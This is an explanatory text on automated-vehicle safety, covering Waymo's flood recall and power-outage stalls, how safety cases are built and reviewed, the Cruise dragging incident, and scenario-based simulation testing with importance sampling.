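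The car slows down, which looks like a compromise between stopping and carrying on. This works beside a van because it gives the sensors time to detect a child hidden behind it. But slowing down isn't enough at a flood, because cameras and lidar mostly register the water's surface and not its depth, so the car could still drive into water that is too deep.

The policy should have made the car turn back even when the risk of losing control was small. Suppose turning back takes ten minutes, and the designers consider loss of control in deep water as bad as a 10,000-minute delay. The car should then turn back whenever the probability of losing control is above 0.1%. Water classed as "potentially untraversable" surely carries a higher risk than that. The decision is harder on a fast road, where a car that stops may get hit from behind. That may be why the defect affected only higher-speed roads,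 though the recall report gives no cause.

The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from times and places with a higher risk of flooded high-speed roads. This narrows the operational design domain (ODD), so the cars encounter fewer floods, but it doesn't improve their decisions when they do. It also relies on weather forecasts, which can't predict flooding from a burst water main. Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May, and NHTSA asked it to supply the missing description of that remedy.

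### The power cut in San Francisco

A car that can't work out what to do can ask a person. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. That person might confirm that a junction is clear or suggest a way round an obstacle, but the car's own software still does the driving.

Help from a human assistant adds judgement where the car's software is weakest, such as understanding a gesture or an odd road layout. It is no help when a child runs out, because even ten seconds would be a quick reply, and a car at 17 mph travels about 76 metres in that time. Assistants also make mistakes. In Austin, Texas, a car stopped for a school bus and sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. An assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing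 school bus* (2026).

Another limit appeared on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). By about 5 p.m., though, there were far more confirmation requests than usual, and cars waited at junctions for replies. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

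In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some had ordinary causes such as congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car. (It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.)

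The company has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a City Hall hearing. Suppose all 70 are working, each answer takes a minute, and there are 800 cars. If each car asks for help once an hour, the assistants receive about 13 requests a minute and could answer 70. But if every car needs help at another junction five minutes after its last answer, the assistants fall behind. At 70 answers a minute, each car gets one every 11.4 minutes and is stationary for 6.4 of those minutes.

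It is sensible for one car to request help when a situation is unclear, but a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once. Staff numbers based on an ordinary day will then be too low. A similar error occurs when a calculation treats two safeguards as independent even though the same event can make both fail.

Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo can now tell its fleet about a regional outage, so that cars don't have to contact an assistant at dark lights. Bayes' rule shows why this should work. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is normally dead, and the software fails to detect a working light in 0.5% of cases. When it detects no light, the probability that the signal is really dead is only about 17%, so it is reasonable for the car to ask an assistant. In an area where 90% of signals are dead, that probability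 rises to 99.9%.

### Where stopping is unsafe

The stalled cars caused problems mainly for other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew, and firefighters had to move one near the burning substation. Seven reports involved blocked public transport, including one vehicle delayed for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

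The agency cautions that its records weren't designed to measure the effect of automated vehicles, and that it is hard to separate the vehicles' effect from the outage's. It also thinks the records undercount the incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right that the company could have withdrawn the fleet sooner, but its engineers had also designed the cars to wait for an answer, which is part of the driving policy.

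The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system that pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3, not level 4. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have to free particular cars first instead of taking requests in order. If the mobile network also fails, the cars may not be able to reach an assistant. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake.

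A stationary car is also dangerous on a railway crossing, in a fast lane just past a bend, or on a road where floodwater is rising. The planner should therefore treat stopping as an action with its own risks, which depend on where the car stops and grow the longer it waits. A careful driver who isn't sure of the way through a junction pulls over before reaching it. An automated car can do the same if it asks for help while there is still a kerb where it can wait, and if it has a safe way to move off when no answer comes.

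## How a safety case is built and reviewed

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. An official deciding whether to approve an automated car can watch it drive in a few situations, but not on every street in every kind of weather. The official therefore asks the developer for a safety case and looks for flaws in it. British nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms had safety cases long before cars did.

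A claim is a statement about the car that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for people on crossings". Evidence is a test result, a calculation or a record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. To turn 10,000 passed tests into a safety case, somebody has to explain why passing them means the car will also stop on a street that wasn't in the tests.

### One claim, worked through

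Suppose a developer claims that its car yields safely to pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights, on roads with limits up to 30 mph. "Safely" needs a limit, so suppose the developer allows one failure to yield in 100,000 encounters. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The developer divides the claim into five subclaims. If all five hold, the car yields.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
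|---|---|
| The car knows where the crossings are | A map survey, and tests of how well the cameras detect road markings |
| It approaches slowly enough to stop for somebody hidden | Track and simulated approaches with a van parked beside the crossing |
| It detects people on or near the crossing in time | Recorded approaches in which reviewers marked every person by hand |
| It decides to give way | Road and simulated encounters with people who walk, run or hesitate |
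| It stops, and stays still until the person is clear | Brake tests on wet and dry roads, including with a faulty component |

The chance that the car fails to yield is at most the sum of the chances that each subclaim fails. This holds even when failures share a cause, whereas multiplying the failure rates of a planner and its checker wrongly assumes that they fail independently. If the developer splits its limit equally among the subclaims, each can be allowed to fail in at most two encounters per million.

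After *n* independent encounters without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 2 per million therefore takes 1.5 million failure-free encounters for each subclaim. Being 95% confident in each of five subclaims guarantees only 75% confidence in all five together. To guarantee 95% overall, the developer needs 99% confidence in each, which takes about 2.3 million failure-free encounters per subclaim. That is too many to stage on a track, so most would have to be simulated, and the developer would then also have to argue that the simulation resembles the road.

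The first subclaim also assumes that the map is up to date. Suppose the city has 1,000 crossings and paints 12 new ones a year, and each takes a month to appear on the map. On average, one crossing in 1,000 is then missing. If the cameras fail to detect the markings at one unmapped crossing in 100, and people use all the crossings equally, the car misses the crossing in one encounter out of 100,000. That is five times what the subclaim allows, and equals the limit for the whole claim.

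A more damaging objection a reviewer might raise is that the evidence of the car giving way omits pedestrians it failed to detect. Suppose the developer searches the car's logs for detected pedestrians, finds 300,000 encounters on the road, and reports that the car gave way in all of them. If the car misses one pedestrian in 1,000, about 300 people are absent from the record, and the car may not have given way to any of them.

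Safety engineers call such an objection a *defeater*. This one shows that the record would look perfect whether or not the car failed to yield. The developer could answer it by having people review raw video of crossings, regardless of what the software detected. If they checked 30,000 encounters and found that the software had missed nobody, the miss rate would probably be below one in 10,000, but the detection subclaim needs a limit 50 times lower. The developer would have to gather more evidence, restrict the claim to easier crossings, or admit that it can't yet support a limit of one in 100,000.

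### What makes a risk unreasonable

The usual top claim in a safety case for an automated car is that the car poses no *unreasonable* risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this relative idea of safety from an absolute one, under which no risk is tolerable. No moving car can meet the absolute standard, and a car designed to come too close to it stops being useful as transport.

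Engineers define risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. In Nolte and colleagues' account, harm begins with a source such as an electrical fault or a gap in what the software can do. The source produces hazardous behaviour, which becomes a hazardous event only in certain circumstances, such as when a pedestrian is nearby. Harm follows if nobody brings the event under control.

Suppose the car at the crossing fails to yield once in 100,000 encounters, and the pedestrian gets out of the way nine times out of ten. The car would then hit someone once in a million encounters. A fleet with a million encounters a week would hit about one pedestrian a week, so the original limit looks much less cautious.

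Under UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, risk is unreasonable if its overall level is higher than for a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. Nolte and colleagues point out that neither text defines "risk".

Philip Koopman and William Widen argue that definitions based on net harm are too narrow because they leave out problems such as burdens on the rest of society. Nolte and colleagues reply that the existing definition of risk already covers these problems if "harm" includes damage to things people value, such as mobility or respect for the law. That is fair as a point about terminology, but a developer who counts only injuries will still leave those harms out unless a regulator tells it to include them.

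### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the safety organisation UL. Koopman led the drafting. It requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a sensor, a test or a number of miles. The standard lists what the case has to cover, including the operational design domain, perception, machine learning, faults, maintenance, software tools and the people who come into contact with the vehicle. A developer who thinks a topic doesn't apply generally has to explain why. The standard also lists common pitfalls, which help a reviewer find what the developer forgot.

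It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a claim in the case. For the crossing, the indicator might be the number of unmapped crossings that cars encounter each month. If that number rises above the threshold, the claim is no longer true, and the developer has to revisit the case even if nobody has been hurt.

UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment. The assessor checks that the case covers what it should and that its argument is coherent. The assessment doesn't certify that the car is as safe as a careful driver, because the standard sets no numerical limit on risk.

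### How Waymo and Aurora organise their cases

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described the company's method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). They divide hazards into three layers:

- architectural hazards, which come from the vehicle's hardware and software, such as a failed brake component;
- behavioural hazards, which come from how the car drives, such as cutting in front of a pedestrian when every part is working;
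- in-service operational hazards, which arise in running the fleet, such as a stranded car that blocks an ambulance.

Waymo then judges the remaining risk against acceptance criteria. Some cover overall performance, such as the predicted rate of collisions at each level of severity. Others cover particular events, since a good average could hide one kind of crossing where the car always fails. The comparison with NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, is one input. Before each new software release enters service, Waymo's safety leadership reviews the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

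This process is sensible, especially in treating each release as a new decision, because an update can break something that worked before. But Waymo's papers explain the kinds of criteria much more fully than the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how demanding the criteria are.

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published a safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and the framework divides this into five claims. The vehicle is *proficient* if it drives safely when everything works, *fail-safe* if it stays safe when parts fail, and *resilient* if it copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The company has to be *trustworthy* and *continuously improving*, which means finding and fixing safety problems.

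Aurora's published framework shows more of the argument's structure because it breaks claims into smaller ones. Waymo's papers explain more about how the company reaches a decision. Neither provides all the evidence an outsider would need to check the conclusion.

The categories can affect what engineers look for. Aurora's resilience claim leads them to ask what the vehicle does after a collision it couldn't avoid. Under Waymo's division, that question could fall under behaviour or fleet operations, so somebody has to make sure one team is responsible for it.

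### What the UN rules require

The 2026 UN rules make the safety case a condition of approval. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs' collection of UN session reports, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The EU's 2022 rules (EUR-Lex) already required a safety management system and reports on vehicles in use.

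A safety management system is the roles, procedures and checks a company uses to control risk. It has to cover the whole life of the driving system and, according to Sidley's account of the draft global technical regulation, includes periodic internal and external audits. Under guidance proposed at UNECE, the authority would check that the company's safety policy covers its principles, the risks of its work, who is responsible for safety, evidence of commitment, and how it engages staff in a culture of safety.

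Some of the proposed edits to that guidance would weaken it. One would replace an expectation that staff competence is "actively developed and maintained" with a focus on whether training plans exist. Another would drop the word "effective" from a passage about communication channels. It is easier for an auditor to check that a channel exists than that it works, but a company can have many channels and still fail to pass on bad news.

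The manufacturer has to test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, complained to NHTSA that the draft gives no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. It also thought the simulation rules were too prescriptive, because they cover the qualifications of individual staff. The first complaint seems stronger, because without a benchmark neither the manufacturer nor the authority can tell when the system has been tested enough. Staff qualifications matter because a simulation can be wrong in ways only a qualified person would notice.

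After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report safety-relevant events and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. The vehicles must also record data about the driving system. The Alliance objected to some of the draft's reporting thresholds because an injury that needs "medical attention" could include one treated with a store-bought bandage, and a car may need towing only because a light knock broke a sensor. Over-reporting wastes some effort, but minor events may be the first sign that a claim in the safety case is false.

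European Commission researchers tested possible indicators on the SHRP2 recordings of ordinary American drivers, which include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary of their UNECE working paper. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These results are encouraging, but cars are bound to be close together just before many crashes, and it is harder to find an indicator that reveals a faulty claim weeks before a crash.

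### Who judges the case

Under Regulation 185, a type-approval authority judges the safety case. This is the government body that approves vehicle designs before they go on sale. Under the global technical regulation, a country may designate another assessor instead, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's review can allow a manufacturer to sell in many countries. At a UN session in January, Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also apply to a country that receives another's approval. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Mutual recognition saves forty countries from having to read the same case, but one reviewer's mistake could affect all of them. A manufacturer can also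 choose where to apply, and may prefer an authority with a reputation for being lenient.

The global technical regulation leaves more to each country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may incorporate all or part of it, or tell the UN forum why it can't. Governments may also set stricter rules. China's delegate described national rules based on the draft but with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

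In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which must be objective and measurable. As the Alliance pointed out, a rule that depends on a reviewer's opinion of an argument fits badly into that system. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so for some time American developers will probably still choose how much of their safety case to show.

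Some practical questions about Regulation 185 are also open. British officials found gaps in the section on assessment, and Britain has asked whether to keep, change or remove it. Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, because a reviewer may not be able to see why such a network acted as it did or to reproduce its behaviour. Those limits would weaken a safety case like the one for the crossing, because its subclaims about detection and giving way depend on somebody being able to test the two separately.

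### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, which would often be the right response. The maneuver was meant to bring the car to what is called a minimal risk condition.

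The hazard that Cruise had failed to control was a person trapped under the car after a collision. A safety case could contain strong evidence about detecting pedestrians, avoiding collisions and clearing traffic lanes and still miss this hazard, because it arises from a combination of the three. The crossing example has the same gap. Its last subclaim is that the car stays still until the pedestrian is clear, but the claim it supports is about yielding, so the case doesn't have to cover what the car does if it hits her.

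Road miles alone would probably not have revealed the problem in time. When Cruise recalled its software, it estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles by then. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is between 5% and 39%, so finding hazards like this in advance depends on somebody imagining them.

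A simple remedy in the draft UN rules is that the system should stay where it is after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". To follow this rule, the car only needs to detect that it has hit something, as the Cruise car did, and doesn't need to work out where the person is. The Alliance objected that help may be slow to arrive in many parts of America. The rule may need exceptions, such as for a car stopped on a railway crossing, but on a city street it is much better to block a lane than to drag somebody.

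Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) also looks at what happened before the impact. He draws a lesson about recognising and responding to nearby collisions, and criticises the idea that reaching a minimal risk condition is an adequate plan in complicated situations. His criticism fits the evidence from San Francisco's power cut, where a car's safest next move depended on what was around it.

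Cruise also failed to give regulators a clear account. In meetings the next day, its staff played or tried to play video of the whole event, but connection problems interfered, and they didn't explain the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel reported that the staff had wanted to let the video show what happened without commentary. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen the full video, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

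Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but didn't find that the evidence established a deliberate attempt to mislead them. Either way, the authority lacked a fact that contradicted the company's safety argument. In-service monitoring can't correct a safety case if the company reports a collision but leaves out the facts that contradict its case.

### Bias, secrecy and paid reviewers

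The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. One example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

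Defenders reply that this safety case was badly prepared, and that a good one includes the strongest objections to its own claims. UL 4600's pitfalls and indicators are meant to force this. They help, but an engineer whose launch date depends on the answer is still unlikely to look as hard for the 300 missing pedestrians as someone whose job is to find them. A separate team with the power to delay a release seems a better remedy than asking the same engineers to be more sceptical.

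Private evidence is a harder problem because developers have legitimate reasons for not publishing some of it. It may contain trade secrets or video of identifiable people, and the Alliance raised both concerns about the UN rules. An approval authority can examine material that the public can't, but even an authority may not get everything. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered separate approvals for driving systems that a supplier sells to several car makers, and they list withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties.

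A developer could publish much more without giving away its software. If it published the claims, limits, assumptions and the reviewer's unresolved objections, outsiders could find mistakes like the out-of-date map, though they would still have to trust the company about its test results.

Payment creates another conflict, because a reviewer who wants more work has a reason not to upset the client. Cruise paid for Quinn Emanuel's report, which was still highly critical of the company. However, as Koopman notes, safety engineering recommendations were outside the report's scope, so the public got a detailed account of the meetings and much less about how to prevent another dragging. A client can limit a review by narrowing its scope, even without influencing the findings. An authority could reduce these problems by choosing the reviewer and setting the scope itself, while still charging the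 developer.

The Alliance doubts that outside review solves much, because it depends on the judgement of reviewers who may lack the technical ability, and would prefer measurable performance criteria. It also considers the draft's rule that driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions" impossible to meet, and would instead require the absence of unreasonable risk. That is more realistic, but no easier to measure, because "unreasonable" has no defined baseline until somebody sets a limit. The Alliance criticises the competent-and-careful standard for the same defect.

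Regulators have reasons not to set the same numerical limit for every vehicle, since a motorway lorry and a city taxi face different hazards and there is little data. They could still require each developer to state its own limits before testing begins. The developer in the crossing example would have to state its limit of one failure in 100,000 encounters, and the authority could calculate that this might mean one pedestrian hit every week.

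## Testing against scenarios in simulation and on the track

Showing that a car yields at crossings could take millions of failure-free encounters, so most of the testing has to happen in simulation. A car cutting in from the next lane is a good scenario for showing how to build such a test, because it is common and can be described with a few numbers.

### From a recording to a pass

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a test that an outside body could run on any automated car without seeing its software. It describes a cut-in with two numbers, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move into the automated car's lane. The other car then holds its speed and does not react to the automated car.

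The team, based mainly at the University of Michigan, extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recorded traffic to find realistic gaps and speeds. For each combination, they calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a crash and compared it with how hard people brake in real cut-ins. They discarded combinations that were trivially easy or impossible and sorted the rest into low, medium and high risk. A high-risk case needs harder braking than people used in about 99% of the recorded cut-ins.

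*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, in 36 cases, with the most in the high-risk region. Each was run three times because driving software doesn't always do the same thing twice. The car passed, which required no collisions in any of the 108 runs.

The researchers designed the set of cases to give 95% confidence in a pass, assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. For cut-ins, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. This is reasonable for a braking formula but less safe for a neural network, which might respond well at a gap of 14 metres and badly at 15. Without the assumption, 108 runs without a crash show at best that the car crashes in fewer than about 3% of runs like these.

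Autoware also over-reacted to the other car 81% of the time. Liu and colleagues warn that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect can cause rear-end crashes. They measure over-reactions, but only collisions count towards the pass mark, so a car can pass the cut-in test by braking hard whenever the other car moves slightly sideways.

### What a simplified cut-in leaves out

UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping regulation, also describes a cut-in with only a few numbers. It assumes the other car keeps a constant forward speed and moves sideways at a constant rate. Real drivers often brake as they change lanes, which can change the result.

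Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second when another car, travelling at 20, starts to cut in 12 metres ahead. The automated car responds after half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the other car keeps its speed, the automated car slows to match it with 7 metres to spare. If the other car is braking at 3 metres per second squared as it moves across, the automated car hits it while going about 5 mph faster.

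In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp of the Dutch research institute TNO measured how much such simplifications matter. They found 2,992 cut-ins in drone recordings of German motorways and kept the 362 in which the car cutting in was slower and less than two seconds ahead. Nobody in the recordings had crashed, so the researchers replayed each cut-in with ten starting gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2. They then repeated the runs with seven simplified versions of the recorded movement and checked how often each produced the same result as the original.

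Adding the other car's average acceleration to the UN version brought the verdicts closer to those from the recordings. Versions in which the other car changed lane instantly usually did much worse. They removed the warning that a gradual lane change gives, so they failed cars that would have coped with the real manoeuvre.

The more worrying error came in the scenario where the car ahead brakes in its own lane. The UN version missed many failures that the recorded braking had produced. A regulator who relied on it could approve a car that crashes when the driver ahead brakes the way people actually do. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the chosen numbers.

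The definition of failure matters at least as much. The table shows how often four driver models failed in the same 3,620 cut-ins, first when only a collision counted and then when the time to collision had to stay above one second:

| Driver model | Collided | Time to collision fell below 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum braking under Regulation 157's cut-in rule | 10% | 62% |
| Fixed-delay model | 15% | 13% |
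| Fuzzy Safety Model | 11% | 6% |
| RSS | 7% | 4% |

Some models have more collisions than near misses because the other car sometimes drove into their side without ever being in front of them. The minimum-braking driver looks slightly better than the Fuzzy Safety Model on collisions, but it fails eleven times as often on time to collision because it brakes late. An assessor who wants to know whether a car is careful would learn more from the time-to-collision results.

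### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Neither set of cut-ins gives a crash rate, because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty, not for how often they occur. Simulating ordinary traffic and counting the crashes would give a rate, but the simulation would have to be very long, because crashes are rare and estimating the rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, takes about 30 of them.

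Testers can instead make dangerous cases common and correct for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the case on the road / probability of the case in the test

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is dangerous, and the car crashes in a tenth of the dangerous ones and in none of the others. Its true crash rate is one per 10,000 cut-ins, so there is a 90% chance that 1,000 ordinary runs will include no crash. If the tester makes half of the 1,000 runs dangerous, about 50 will end in a crash. Dangerous cut-ins are then 500 times as common as in ordinary traffic, so each crash is counted as 1/500 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.1 crashes in 1,000 runs, which matches the true rate of one in 10,000. The tester would need more than half a million ordinary runs to get the same precision.

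The method is unreliable for crashes in cases the tester expects to be safe. In this example, an ordinary cut-in has a weight of about 2, so a single crash in one would raise the estimate from 1 to 21 per 10,000. If the tester had run only dangerous cases, that crash could never have appeared, so every kind of case that can cause a crash must have some chance of being included in the test.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, showed that this could work in flowing traffic as well as in single manoeuvres. They trained a neural network to control when a nearby vehicle did something dangerous, discarding the more than 99% of training moments in which no crash was close. In one motorway simulation, the automated car crashed about once in 6 million 400-metre tests in natural traffic, and about once in 300 with the network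 controlling the dangerous behaviour. After reweighting to correct for the added danger, the two methods gave matching crash rates, but testing with the network took 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million.

Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent in the hostile traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. The crashes had different weights in the estimate, so it required roughly 290 of them instead of 30.

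Liu and colleagues have since applied a similar method to Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has roundabouts and signalled junctions. They estimate that Autoware crashes roughly once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is a research platform, and they don't suggest it drives as well as commercial systems.

The sampler selects dangerous moments by estimating how likely a calibrated model of a *human* driver is to crash. This could be a problem for software that fails at things people find easy, because its crashes would tend to happen in cases the sampler rates as low-risk, where a few heavily weighted events determine the estimate.

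*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures what share of all possible scenarios is dangerous, without using probabilities. This needs no data on how often each scenario occurs, but the share depends on the range of conditions an engineer chooses to include. If the engineer raises the upper limit on gaps from 50 metres to 100, most of the new cases will be safe, and the dangerous share could nearly halve with no change to the car.

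### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

In the tests Waymo published in 2022, its software had to do at least as well as NIEON, the company's model of an attentive driver. The result therefore depended on which conflicts the tests included. Kusano and colleagues first listed possible conflicts by combining road users, manoeuvres and road layouts. They compared the list with crash databases and recordings of human crashes and near-crashes, then added conflicts from Waymo's own test drives.

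When Waymo prepared to carry passengers in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it started from the scenarios it had used in suburban Chandler and looked for how the new areas differed. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. The team added scenarios of people breaking away from a crowd, scooter riders swerving out of a crossing, and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery lorry.

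The researchers also checked that the tests could separate good drivers from bad ones. If changing NIEON's response time made no significant difference to its collisions in a group of scenarios, they added more scenarios to that group. This is good practice, because if drivers who respond quickly and slowly pass a test equally often, an assessor can't use it to determine which of them the software resembles.

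The full set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo counted both collisions and serious-injury events, with a lower injury threshold for child pedestrians than for adults. The software met the criteria for both. But Kusano and colleagues publish no scores, so an outsider can't tell by how much the software beat NIEON or where it was weakest.

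The collision count leaves out impacts purely to the rear of Waymo's car. The tests also don't estimate the risk that a third vehicle hits the car after an emergency stop. As in the Michigan cut-in test, braking too hard does little to worsen a car's result.

The number of collisions can also rise when the driving improves. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the old one because it braked early where the old one had passed close by. Waymo judged the new behaviour more conservative and accepted it, since the release still met the criteria. That was probably the right decision, but engineers had to examine individual runs to reach it.

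### What makes a simulator credible

A simulator that gives the software a perfect list of objects can't reveal a perception failure. Waymo mostly used sensor data recorded on a test track, including its noise, and sometimes altered the other vehicle's position or speed to make the conflict more urgent. It generated synthetic sensor data for cases that were too dangerous or impractical to stage. It also added realistic computing delays, because a simulated car that computes faster than the real one will brake earlier than the real one would.

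Waymo ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision results rarely varied by more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but its results could still be wrong. So before each launch, Waymo also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track. It required the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and the simulated car to be level with or ahead of the real one in most runs.

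This check is useful but weaker than it sounds. If the real car hits nothing on the track, any simulator meets the first requirement. The scenarios also had to use soft mannequins so that the real car could hit them safely. The check therefore covered pedestrians and cyclists, although 52% of the full set of scenarios involved conflicts with vehicles.

Feng and colleagues avoided the danger by testing a real car among virtual traffic on an empty track. They needed 156 runs at one track and 117 at another to estimate crash rates to within 30%. The tests included real tyres, brakes and computing delays, although the other drivers were still simulated.

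Simulated road users also need to react to the car under test, which the replayed vehicles in Waymo's training experiments could not do. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator whose traffic responds to the car, so it can find failures specific to that car. Liu and colleagues used it to test Autoware and found that the car stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts. The developers then fixed the fault, which is decent evidence that generated traffic can expose real bugs.

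It is harder to show that dangerous situations occur as often in generated traffic as in real traffic. Simulated human drivers in the Michigan study crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This close agreement is partly built in, because the method involves adjusting the rates of simulated human errors until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. Liu and colleagues had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at signals to compare with the simulation. An accurate prediction for a town whose crash records were not used in the adjustment would be much stronger evidence.

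*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing crash simulations are biased in how road users behave, how vehicles move and which crashes occur. Its simulator, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users, which should make the crashes more believable. Records of human crashes may still be a poor guide to the crashes that happen around automated cars, such as one caused by a sudden stop no human would make.

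### Situations missing from the list

A scenario described by six numbers, each with ten possible values, has a million versions, not counting changes in the weather. No tester can run every version of every scenario, so Waymo samples representative ones. Kinds of scenario that nobody has listed are a greater difficulty.

Waymo has published a rare measurement of how many conflicts its test scenarios miss. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed moments when a test driver had taken over from the software, all in conflicts that somebody else had started. The existing scenarios didn't cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in some new way. The scenarios probably missed a smaller share of all conflicts, because the selection favored hard cases. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but that doesn't show how many others remained.

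The Good–Turing estimate, a rule from statistics, puts the chance that the next conflict is of an unrecorded kind at roughly the share of recorded conflicts whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 30 of 1,000 recorded conflicts are the only ones of their kind, about 3% of future conflicts will be of unrecorded kinds. A fleet with 1,000 conflicts a week would then meet about 30 conflicts of unrecorded kinds in the first week. The estimate depends on how narrowly the kinds are defined, and it assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic.

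Sharing data helps because an event that is rare in one country may be well documented in another. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) describe European projects that let a tester search several scenario databases at once. The projects are also developing measures of how well the results cover an operational design domain, but these measures can't account for situations that are missing from all the databases.

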